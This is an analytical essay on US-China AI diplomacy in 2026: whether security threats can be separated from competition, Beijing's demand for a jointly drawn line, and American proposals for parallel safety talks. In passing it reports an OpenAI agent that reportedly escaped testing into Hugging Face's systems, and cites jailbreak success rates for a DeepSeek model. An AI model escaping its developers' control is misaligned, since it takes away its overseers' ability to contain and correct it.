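# Separating AI Security Threats from Technological Competition between the United States and China, and the Case for Jointly Agreed Limits

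## What it means to separate AI security from competition

Yuyuantantian (also written Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, wrote on 30 August 2026 that a "clear distinction must be drawn between genuine security threats and mere technological competition". The post appeared less than four weeks before Xi Jinping was due to meet Donald Trump in Washington. Beijing often uses the account to signal official thinking, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The account's writers set the condition for any talks on artificial intelligence (AI) that the line "must be drawn jointly by all participating parties".

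An AI security threat is a danger of serious harm from an AI system, either because somebody misuses it or because it acts outside human control. Technological competition is the rivalry between firms and states for better models, chips, markets and standards. Most people in Washington and Beijing would accept that both exist, but they disagree about what counts as a threat and whether the two can be separated when the same product is both a security threat and part of the competition.

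### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. In late 2026, the American ones come from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Chinese models closest to them in capability come from Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), Z.ai (also called Zhipu, which makes GLM) and DeepSeek.

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers need to train a model and run it for users. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from a company with a large stake in the matter, ranks compute as the most important ingredient of AI. The United States has roughly 16 times as much compute as China, according to an estimate in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Export controls are government rules that ban or require a licence for the sale of goods or technology abroad, and the United States uses them to keep China from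 getting the best AI chips and the machines that make them.

Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers it learned in training). Most of the leading Chinese developers release their best models this way. A company or government can then adapt the model and run it on its own systems, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed out when Moonshot announced such a release.

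In distillation, a developer puts millions of questions to a stronger model, records the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of doing this in "malicious campaigns", and Beijing called the accusation groundless (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

### How close the two countries' models are

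According to 80,000 Hours, China's best models at the beginning of December 2026 scored about as well across dozens of tests as American models had six and a half months earlier. That is close to the average lag of seven months that the research group Epoch AI has found since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI's analyst Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a similar lag for hacking skills alone, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models. In the spring, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind.

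Other measures give more extreme results in both directions. In July Axios declared the American lead erased after Moonshot's new Kimi model beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). In early October a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst measured a gap of 3 per cent on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). By late November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on Artificial Analysis's broader index, while the best Chinese model scored 47, more than a quarter lower. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported those scores and an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months, because Chinese labs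 were losing access to both rented American chips and the outputs of American models.

The figures are more consistent than they seem. On LiveBench, the best DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4, but when scores are this close, a difference of a couple of points can represent several months of work. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese. Artificial Analysis had also just changed its method in a way that put Chinese models somewhat further behind. The lag in months is more useful for discussing danger because it gives a rough estimate of when a worrying ability in an American model will appear in a Chinese model that anyone can download.

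All of these tests compare publicly available models. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have far better models in-house and take months to release them, while Z.ai probably releases its models within days. The gap between the laboratories is therefore probably larger than the gap between their public models.

None of this has settled the argument in Washington about whether the US lead is safe. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* attributes the unease to factors the tests leave out, such as China's electricity supply, engineers and data, most of which matter less at the frontier than people suppose.

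### Why the two subjects became entangled

A frontier model is a general-purpose tool. If it is good at finding flaws in software, a bank can use it to repair its systems, and a thief or an army can use it to break in. Anthropic's Mythos has this skill, and Chinese officials have raised two complaints about it, Bloomberg reported. They fear that somebody will use it as a weapon against China, and they ask why Anthropic refuses to let China use it for normal purposes. The two complaints are compatible because the same model can be used in both ways.

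Anthropic's other models also matter to both commerce and security. Its coding tool, Claude Code, is a commercial success, and Yuyuan Tantian (2026) cites a figure that 39 per cent of the world's developers use it. Yuyuan Tantian also notes that China's industry ministry named the tool as a security risk because it could send users' location and identity data abroad without their consent. *Anthropic and the Trump Administration in Direct Confrontation*, by Yao and Li (2026) of Fudan University in Shanghai, reports that in July 2025 Claude became the first commercial large language model on the American military's classified networks.

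Americans make the same argument about Chinese firms. Tarun Chhabra runs national security policy at Anthropic and earlier worked on technology in Joe Biden's White House. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he argues that China's big cloud companies already serve its security agencies and will naturally add AI to what they provide. He calls it a safe assumption that anything useful to the military will reach it. That is a judgement about how the Chinese state deals with its companies, and it would apply equally to harmless and dangerous products.

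Open-weight models make AI security harder to separate from competition. When CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get round its safeguards. But responders have also used an open model from Z.ai to bring an American system under control, after an OpenAI agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes the incident in an essay for *Foreign Policy*, which the centre also published in Chinese as *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao, 2026). The essay takes the incident as evidence that the two countries need each other when AI systems fail.

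The same essay describes how rivalry has influenced security policy. Washington has restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and connected power inverters on cybersecurity grounds. China's vulnerability database listed an alleged backdoor in Claude, and the technology group Alibaba then banned the model internally. Each step may have had a sound technical reason, but to the other country it also looked like an attempt to hurt a competitor.

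### Safety, security and *anquan*

Translation adds to the confusion because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and translators must choose between them from context. English-speaking specialists mostly use "AI safety" for extreme risks, such as loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. As Sheehan (2024) explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, *anquan* covers much more, from the cybersecurity of models to the control of politically sensitive content.

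China's early rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations to stop the spread of content that was politically sensitive or infringed citizens' rights. An American official who heard only that Chinese firms must pass "safety evaluations" might think the firms were testing for loss of control. It would be just as easy to make the opposite mistake and dismiss every mention of *anquan* as censorship. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for oversight of AI *anquan* in a major policy document, next to passages on disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity. Sheehan infers from this placement that the party meant large-scale dangers to the public, though he could not tell which ones.

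Xiao's essay, which exists in both English and Chinese, illustrates the problem. In the English text, Xi gives a speech on "AI safety" and the Trump administration issues orders on "AI security". The Chinese text loses this distinction because it uses *rengong zhineng anquan* for both. Bloomberg's English account of the Yuyuantantian post also alternates between American "safety boundaries" and "security boundaries", which may well be one phrase in the original.

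So the "genuine security threats" of the opening quotation could mean a runaway system, a backdoor in a coding tool, or a challenge to political order. A long-standing party slogan, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," broadens the word further. Taken literally, it makes falling behind a security threat in itself, which leaves no competition to separate from security. English has separate words for safety and security, but Americans do not distinguish them carefully either. Tsinghua CISS, the centre where Xiao works, believes that Washington's discussion of safety has increasingly merged with national security, and that distillation, once a technical question of optimisation, has become a national security matter.

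### Three senses of separation

People who want to "separate" security from competition may be asking for any of three things.

In separate talks, governments discuss AI risk apart from chips, tariffs and market access, and do not trade concessions on one for concessions on the other. They need not agree on who is right in those other disputes. Separate talks are attractive because a crowded agenda tends to push AI aside. An opinion piece in Common Dreams, *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, complains that trade and resources took up most of the Trump–Xi summit in September 2026.

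**Separate classification** means sorting matters into security threats and competition under an agreed rule. Rival cycling teams, for example, share a list of banned substances and treat anything not on it as ordinary training. Yuyuantantian's writers demanded this kind of classification and also wanted the United States and China to write the rule together. This is much harder to achieve than separate talks, because both sides must accept the same definition and then decide how to classify everything that is dual-use, meaning useful both for safety or civilian purposes and for military power or greater capability. Cycling has a similar problem with medicines that treat a sick rider but would also make a healthy one faster.

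**Separate measures** means that a government may justify a restriction only by naming a danger it addresses, not by the wish to stay ahead. Similarly, a town inspector may close a restaurant because it has rats, but not because the mayor's brother owns a competing one. A government can adopt this principle on its own, without a treaty. The principle is harder to apply when a restriction addresses a real danger and also gives the country a competitive advantage. The long dispute over chip controls is largely about whether they do both.

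A person can accept one of these and reject another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that global pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier development so that safeguards can keep up, "will require cooperation with China". In the same essay he called for continued limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China to preserve the United States' lead, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He is willing to discuss shared risk while the chip dispute continues, which amounts to separate talks or something close to them. But he does not accept separate measures, because he justifies the limits partly as a way to stay ahead.

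Amodei could answer that a Chinese lead is the danger he has named. But if falling behind counts as a danger, every restriction on a competitor passes the test, and the principle of separate measures rules nothing out. The principle can exclude a measure only after somebody has decided what counts as a security threat and what counts as competition.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute expressed the Chinese doubt to WYSO by asking, if Washington wants help with frontier safety while restricting China's access to compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Xiao's partial answer is that the two governments should talk about shared risks while they compete, and should refrain from new sanctions or technology restrictions just before they meet. This would keep the talks separate and slightly restrain the measures, without requiring an agreed list of threats. Yuyuantantian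 takes almost the opposite position. It wants the list, but it described the negotiation as "a continuation of all the earlier problems" rather than a technical dialogue, so it hardly regards the talks as separate. A trade negotiator could also insist that every restriction be tied to a specific danger, yet be happy to bargain over AI risk and tariffs in one package because a bigger package leaves more to trade.

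### Official contacts, 2024 to 2026

- **May 2024:** American and Chinese officials hold a dialogue on AI, the last for more than two years.
- **November 2024:** Biden and Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons.
- **October 2025:** Trump and Xi, meeting in Busan, South Korea, agree to "work together" on AI.
- **May 2026:** Trump and Xi take up a government dialogue on AI in Beijing; Xiao counts this as an agreement, Lim and Kok as a discussion not yet formalised.
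- **20 September 2026:** After meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announces that the dialogue is established.
- **24 September 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Washington.

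## China's demand that the line be drawn jointly

Yuyuan Tantian's *Anthropic得了美国病* ("Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease", 2026) is a long post that mostly attacks Anthropic. It proposes a joint line near the end and mentions the planned talks with Washington only in the closing paragraphs. The attack matters to the demand because the post uses Anthropic as its example of what goes wrong when one side alone decides what counts as dangerous.

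### The argument of the post

The writers start with Claude Code and what they see as its tendency to act without asking. They report that in January a developer outside China noticed the tool contacting a website every few seconds, raised the issue, and got no substantive answer. Other developers found that it sent Anthropic the address of a website before the user had approved the visit. In March Anthropic added an "auto mode", in which the tool itself decides which actions need permission, and on 14 August it made this the default. The writers complain that each time the user gives up more control to the system.

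They also argue that the American government, which should be guarding the boundary, keeps retreating from it. They cite an executive order on frontier models. The first version would have given officials access to a model for 90 days before its release, while the final one allows 30 days and makes participation voluntary. They believe Washington gave way to protect its technological dominance. Trump said something similar on 29 July, when he told reporters that he did not want restrictions that would leave the United States second to China, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*.

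The post's central complaint is about what the writers call *dingyiquan*, the power to define. They say Anthropic first got into government through its safety expertise, then spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 and gave $40 million to an organisation concerned with regulating AI risk. In their view, a company that regulators are supposed to oversee is therefore helping to decide which models are dangerous and when the government should keep one off the market. The writers see the same thing happening between countries. They argue that Washington wants to make its own safety boundaries the default rules for the world, and that "control" of frontier models would mean China accepting an order that American companies had helped to design.

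Their first principle is that negotiators must distinguish real security threats from technological competition. The writers accuse the United States of calling Chinese models a threat when the models are merely cheaper and more open. They argue that if an American company decides what counts as unsafe, its competitors will always end up on the "unsafe" side. They want a scientific definition that both sides can accept, so that the two countries can jointly test and restrict capabilities that could cause serious damage. Ordinary research and commercial use, they say, should be free of secret interference. The writers do not name a single capability, or say who would do the testing or how bad a result would have to be to justify restricting a capability.

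The other principle is that the United States must show that its rules bind its own companies before it asks China to limit releases or disclose risks. Washington should investigate these companies, publish the purpose, scope and rules of their "identification mechanisms", and have them accept third-party audits. The term probably refers to Anthropic's methods for recognising users in China, since Bloomberg reported that the company cut off Chinese-controlled firms in 2025 on national security grounds. The writers hold that substantive talks can begin only after Washington has done all this.

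The argument about the power to define is good whoever makes it. A company that gains from a restriction on its rivals should not be the only judge of whether the restriction is necessary. But the paper does not keep to its own distinction. Its complaint about website addresses being sent to a server without permission is a fair privacy concern if it is true, but has little to do with capabilities that could cause serious damage. The paper also objects to a setting that lets Claude Code skip its permission checks, though the user has to switch it on and its name begins with "dangerously". Chinese companies would very much like to displace Claude Code, so an American reader could ask whether the warnings about it are a security finding or a way to win back customers, the same question the paper raises about American warnings.

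The principle of equal rules also looks one-sided, because the United States has to go first and the writers ask for no matching audit of Chinese companies. Such an audit would find gaps in safety reporting. Only five of China's ten leading developers published safety test results with any release over the past year, according to an opinion column that Jewish World Review reposted.

### How much authority the account has

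Officials can use Yuyuantantian, a state broadcaster's account, to try out a condition in public and see how the other side reacts, without having to defend it afterwards, because a post there is not a government position. Foreign reporters read the account closely for this reason, but they cannot tell from a post alone which sentences an official wanted and which the writers added.

Some evidence suggests that Beijing had not settled its position. In July Chinese officials were still trying to find out what the talks would cover, partly so that they could decide whom to send, according to Bloomberg. Four days after the post, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua published the English version of her essay for *Foreign Policy*, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). She concedes that Beijing had yet to set out a clear agenda or specific objectives in public, which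 left the Americans to shape much of the agenda. She may have written this before the post appeared, but it would still be odd for a well-placed scholar to publish it that week if people in Beijing regarded the post as the official agenda.

Beijing also agreed to open the dialogue three weeks later, apparently without any American audit, so the demand that Washington go first was probably an initial negotiating position.

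On 19 September, the day before Bessent announced the dialogue, Yuyuan Tantian published a second attack, *3年13次修改用户隐私协议，Anthropic将全球用户数据交给美情报机构* (2026), which accuses Anthropic of handing the world's user data to American intelligence agencies. The article describes a company that gathers data from everywhere to define "threats", hires its own people to analyse the data, and then turns its in-house standards into American ones. Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had just called for AI development to slow down, and the article concludes that the three wanted to slow only the people catching up with them. Unlike the first attack, it does not offer joint testing.

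### What the government says in its own name

In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, delivered at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi (2026) called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". In the next sentence he asked countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI, and to oppose placing one country's security above that of others. Beijing uses "overstretching national security" to mean calling commercial or technological matters security matters in order to restrict them.

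The first half was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. She was less sure what he meant. "Controllable" has long been a common word in Chinese AI policy, and it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted in the same forum that safety used to come near the bottom of Chinese leaders' remarks on AI and moved up as Chinese models approached the frontier. Lu left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic.

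Xi asked for "a consensus-based global governance framework", with an important role for the United Nations, rather than a line drawn by two countries. He presented the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai as a step toward this. His proposal would involve more countries than the one in the post, but it is much vaguer, and he did not propose any joint tests.

The Foreign Ministry's statements are mostly replies to Americans. On 14 September, two days after Amodei published his call for a slowdown combined with chip limits, the spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", which he said would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", as The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reported. Both replies objected to a proposal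 that called for both China's help and continued limits on China, but neither addressed whether slower development would be safer.

The September summit did not end these complaints. On 17 November Guo accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security too far and abusing export controls, and called the measures "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". When reporters asked six days later about Trump's plan to sell China only less advanced chips, he referred them to that position, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*.

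Complaining that national security is being overstretched implies that it has a proper limit, but neither Xi nor Guo has said where that limit is. Until somebody does, Beijing can make the complaint about any restriction it dislikes, whether or not the restriction addresses a real danger. An agreed definition would help, and it would constrain Beijing as well as Washington, because some American restrictions would presumably meet it.

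### The scholars' version

Chinese academics have made the case more carefully. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Cai Cuihong, who helps to run an AI governance centre at Fudan University, set out three conditions for cooperation in an essay summarised in AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. First, cooperation should be reciprocal, with both sides exchanging incident reports and methods for testing models. She warns that China will not be "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. Second, cooperation should be limited to high-risk matters such as cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, loss of control, critical infrastructure and nuclear command. Third, it should be open to other countries, so that AI governance does not become a club for a few technological powers.

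Cai's second condition supplies much of the detail that the post left out. She gives a short list of what belongs on the security side and says that civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange and the movement of skilled people should normally stay off it. Her lists are specific enough that an American negotiator could dispute particular entries. The first would be open-source models, since somebody who downloads one can use it for a cyberattack, which is on her security list.

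Xiao (2026) had made a related argument the day before in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*. She warned that "excessive securitisation of technology" deepens mistrust, and that safety cooperation becomes politically difficult when people treat every advance in AI as one side's loss. She accepts that AI has serious military and economic importance and that no major power wants to fall behind, but she objects that Washington now sees AI only in terms of rivalry.

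Another essay from Fudan University tries to trace this overstretching over time. The Biden administration described its technology controls as a "small yard" with a high fence, meaning strict limits on a few critical items. The Fudan author argues that the yard kept growing as Washington added chips, chipmaking equipment, software and high-bandwidth memory, and that in Trump's second term the aim shifted to dominating the global AI ecosystem. The longer list is weaker evidence of overstretching than it seems, because AI chips need fast memory, and a government worried only about security might also have found that it had to control both. The aim of dominance is harder to explain by security alone, because the Trump administration, in its 2025 AI plan, openly seeks to export the full set of American hardware, models, applications and standards to allies.

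Other Chinese writers focus on American motives. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some experts see a historical pattern in which Washington seeks guardrails when its technological lead is small and turns to pressure when the lead is large. In 2026 Washington has been doing both at once, which does not fit the pattern very well. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic called for a pause within days of filing for a share sale that could value it at nearly $1 trillion. Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, in a People's Daily Online article that East View Press carries in English, regards talk of a "China threat" as a frequent American tactic. Any of these motives could be real, but a company with shares to sell can still be right about a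 danger, so the danger has to be examined directly.

### Beijing's own list of threats

The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Chen Yixin, head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published his own. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that one of the six principal AI risks he named was a threat to the security of the political regime. Chen warned that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could endanger political, institutional and ideological security as well as critical information infrastructure. He also accused "certain nations", meaning the United States, of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere.

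This makes it awkward for Beijing to accuse others of stretching the concept. A chatbot that gives a Chinese student a frank history of the 1989 Tiananmen protests could easily count as a threat to ideological security under Chen's heading, and no American government could sign a definition that covered it. His complaint about "certain nations" causes a different problem. If America's lead in AI, and its use of that lead, are a security matter for China, then Americans can just as fairly claim that a Chinese lead would be a security matter for them, a claim Beijing calls overstretching.

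Chinese officials have an answer to the first problem, though they did not offer it in response to Chen's essay. They hold that countries should respect one another's systems. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina notes that the Chinese internet regulator's new initiative on AI agents includes a section on respecting diverse governance models. On this view, each state manages political order at home by its own rules, and the international list covers only dangers that cross borders. The position is coherent, because states with different domestic rules can still agree to limit a danger they share. Cai's short list follows the same approach by leaving out ideology.

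It is less clear that the two lists would stay separate. Xiao suggests that the two governments could coordinate their responses to AI-generated disinformation and deepfakes, but Chinese and American officials may mean very different things by those terms. Costigan doubts that Beijing would keep its political preferences out of the matter at all. Her example is Taiwan, which is building a language model in traditional characters using its own government's data. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting this, despite its frequent calls for respect for other cultures.

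The answer also has a drawback for China. If Beijing may apply a broad idea of security at home and use it against Claude Code, Washington may do the same with Chinese robots or Chinese models. A defender of the Chinese position could reply that Guo's phrase "long-arm jurisdiction" refers instead to American rules that interfere with China's trade with third countries. That distinction is real and would make the charge of overstretching narrower and more defensible, but it would not cover everything Beijing complains about. For example, Anthropic does not interfere with anybody else's trade when it refuses to sell its own model to Chinese companies.

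### Judging the model or its owner

The post proposes judging models by their capabilities, so that a dangerous ability counts as dangerous in an American model as much as in a Chinese one. It objects that Americans judge Chinese models by where they come from, but people in Beijing judge American models the same way. Wu Xinbo, who directs Fudan's Center for American Studies, told Bloomberg that China's worry about Anthropic is part of a wider anxiety about American AI companies, which can collect customers' data and share it with their government or military. That worry is about who owns the model, so it would remain even if the model itself were harmless. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra has the same worry about Chinese cloud companies.

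Neither side is likely to give this up, because for some dangers the owner matters. A laboratory test cannot show whether a program that finds flaws in power stations will be run by the stations' own engineers or by a foreign army. The owner matters much less when a system escapes its developer's control or a criminal gang gets hold of it.

Xiao's own proposals avoid the difficulty. She borrows three categories of risk from the International AI Safety Report, an expert survey led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic effects such as those on jobs and children. None of these categories covers what one government might deliberately do to the other with AI. In May, Bessent similarly described the aim of the talks as keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. This focus makes agreement easier because neither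 government is the suspect, but it leaves out much of what the two governments fear from each other.

### What "jointly" would require

Suppose a Chinese company is about to release an open-weight model that can break into the networks of small firms. The US government calls the release a security threat. The Chinese government replies that American companies already sell models with the same ability and object to this one only because it is cheaper. What would it mean for the two governments to jointly draw the line between a security threat and competition?

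A jointly drawn line could mean **a veto for each side**, so that nothing counts as a threat until both governments agree. The post's demand for a definition that both can accept suggests this reading. If neither may restrict anything without the other's consent, the company can go ahead while they disagree, and Beijing would also need Washington's permission to warn people about Claude Code. Neither government would accept that. If each keeps its own restrictions until they agree, the veto is harmless, but the joint list starts out empty and grows only where the two already think alike. The 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons is one such entry. Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, wants to build on it with "red lines" that both sides can accept.

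Drawing the line jointly could mean **common tests**. Both countries would run the same tests on their models, and any model that scored above an agreed level would face the same limit, whoever had made it. This is the most natural reading of the post's sentence about joint testing and joint restriction, and it would take the decision away from companies like Anthropic. The two countries would then argue about where to set the level. If it is just below what American laboratories' models already score, Chinese developers will suspect that the Americans want to stop them from catching up. The kind of limit matters too, because a ban on releasing dangerous models as open weights would formally apply to everyone but would mostly affect Chinese companies.

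Drawing the line jointly could also mean **consultation**, in which each government tells the other which danger it has in mind, listens to the objections and then decides for itself. Xiao's proposal for a regular technical working group would need little more than this, and so would Cai's exchange of testing methods. This version is the easiest to start and might discourage restrictions that nobody can explain. But it would not satisfy Yuyuantantian, because each government would keep the power to define the danger, and in practice most of that power would stay with the one that controls the best chips and models.

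The phrase "all participating parties" also raises the question of who else gets a say. Xi wants a global framework, and Cai objects to closed clubs. If only Washington and Beijing draw the line, other countries will have as much reason to complain about rules made elsewhere as the post's writers have now.

The demand is probably most workable if it means common tests for a few dangers that neither side wants, with consultation on the rest. Some Chinese experts already hold views close to this. At a forum in Hong Kong in December, Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen, rejected a general slowdown but accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. That standard would cover developers of any nationality. It may be difficult to apply in time, though. Xue Lan of Tsinghua cautioned at the same session that companies may not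 know beforehand when a model will cross the limits they have set for it.

Gong Ke, who runs an AI strategy institute, wants the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report to each other, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. This is a smaller task, and about the easiest joint definition they could attempt, because they would only have to classify an accident after it had happened.

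## The American case for keeping AI risk talks apart from trade and chips

Yuyuantantian proposes that negotiators start by agreeing on what counts as a security threat, but most American writers who favour separation would leave that for later and start with a few dangers that both countries already fear. They also oppose either government offering chips or tariff cuts in exchange for safety measures. Their argument relies on self-interest, so it should hold even if the two governments distrust each other and keep competing.

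### Self-interest without trust

Some harms from AI can cross borders no matter which country is ahead. In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, Knight and Singer (2026) give the example of someone using a model to engineer a pathogen or attack hospital networks. The victims are no better off if the attacker or the model's developer is in the other country. Knight and Singer cite US government tests in which an older DeepSeek model accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models. Standard jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safety controls, drew harmful answers from it 94 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for comparable American systems. An American hospital would be safer if DeepSeek fixed these weaknesses, even if the fix also won DeepSeek more customers.

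China has a similar interest in American safeguards. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by Adam Conner and two colleagues for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, suggests that the Chinese Communist Party thinks it can handle its own laboratories. The party probably worries more that an American laboratory will rush out a model nobody can control. If that model caused chaos across China, it could threaten the party's hold on power. This is a guess about the party's thinking, though Beijing's alarm over Anthropic's Mythos is consistent with it.

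Talks can be useful even if officials do not believe each other. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) imagines Chinese officials who say they take some risk "very seriously" and are testing for it. The Americans cannot take their word for it, but in a long technical conversation they can often tell whether the other side has thought hard about the problem. Sheehan wants each side to become more confident that the other understands the risks, not that its intentions are good. A well-briefed delegation could still describe tests that no laboratory runs, so the talks would be better evidence of what a side understands than of what it does.

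Self-interest supports some safety measures much better than others. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), argue that Washington can benefit from cooperation without trusting China, sharing frontier models or slowing down. They also describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. A laboratory that slows down alone may lose its edge. A company that reports a failure helps everyone else but bears the consequences itself.

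Testing is easier to support than limits on development, because a developer that finds a dangerous flaw in its own model protects its own customers and country first. A government can want testing whatever its rival does. Slowing down alone is much harder to support, and without an agreement, self-interest may produce the race that people hoped to avoid. This helps explain why most of the American proposals concentrate on testing and postpone any limit on development.

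### Why not pay for safety with chips

In a "chips for safety" deal, Washington would ease its controls on advanced chips and Beijing would promise stronger safety measures. Scott Singer of Carnegie, who co-wrote the *Foreign Affairs* article, wants Washington to refuse any such deal, as it did in 2024. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), he also calls a grand bargain to ease the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. Sheehan argues that a promise made in exchange for chips would achieve little, because the problem of making AI safe keeps changing. Progress takes a sustained desire to solve it, which a government making a half-hearted concession will not have.

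Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that "Existential risks can't become bargaining chips." Suppose Beijing promised to test every new model for hacking skills in return for better chips. Chinese developers could keep the promise by running last year's test on this year's model, though the test might miss new dangers. Developers who feared those dangers themselves would keep looking for them. The deal would also make safety depend on trade. If Congress blocked the chips, Beijing could stop the tests, and American hospitals would be less safe. Worse, a government that expects something in return for safety has a reason to hold back measures it would otherwise have taken.

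The argument is weaker for promises that outsiders can check. If China agreed not to release open-weight models above a certain hacking score, anyone could see whether such a model had appeared online, and Beijing's motive would matter much less. Somebody would still have to measure the score honestly, and Washington could not take back the chips it had sold if Beijing changed its mind. But these problems with one bargain do not show that every bargain is worthless.

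Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, however, thinks Washington should consider loosening its chip export controls in exchange for a safety pact with China, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and points out that they have not kept China from building powerful AI.

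### What the specialists would discuss

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose regular meetings between technical experts from US and Chinese government agencies. The meetings would cover three risks: models that help with cyberattacks, models that help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable models whose mistakes could wreck critical infrastructure. The experts would show each other how they test for these risks before a release and how they reduce them. Each government could adopt any of the other's methods, but its own safety work would not depend on what the other did.

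MacCarthy and Schonander's plan requires only separate talks, which would exclude three subjects: American export controls, pressure on China to give up open-weight models, and Chinese access to American models. The experts could still discuss how to make an open-weight model harder to misuse. MacCarthy and Schonander also warn American officials not to use the safety talks to hold back the capabilities of Chinese models, which is the purpose of export controls. They would consider red lines and limits on releases only after the two governments had built some trust.

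Sheehan calls his version "AI safety in parallel", and the Brookings writers borrow it from him. He puts more weight on what each government does at home, where he expects the most important decisions. The talks would help both governments make those decisions well and keep each from assuming that the other had abandoned safety. He would even let a rival have a technique that made its models 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. He thinks Americans could also learn from China's working system for registering and testing models, though he would not copy its controls on speech.

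Sheehan's version also needs only separate talks, and their failure would damage it least. If a tariff dispute ended the meetings, American and Chinese developers would lose useful information, but neither government would have a reason to drop its own safety rules, because it never offered them in exchange for anything.

Knight and Singer want the two countries to agree on more. The countries would agree on a set of severe dangers that plainly threaten both, then develop common practices for testing and safeguards. For example, experts could discuss how to organise a red team (a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses) without revealing which attacks worked. Knight and Singer want these conversations "divorced from the ups and downs" of the wider relationship, which requires separate talks. Their proposal also requires some separate classification, because somebody has to decide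 which dangers go on the list. But the list would cover only what to test for, not which trade restrictions were legitimate.

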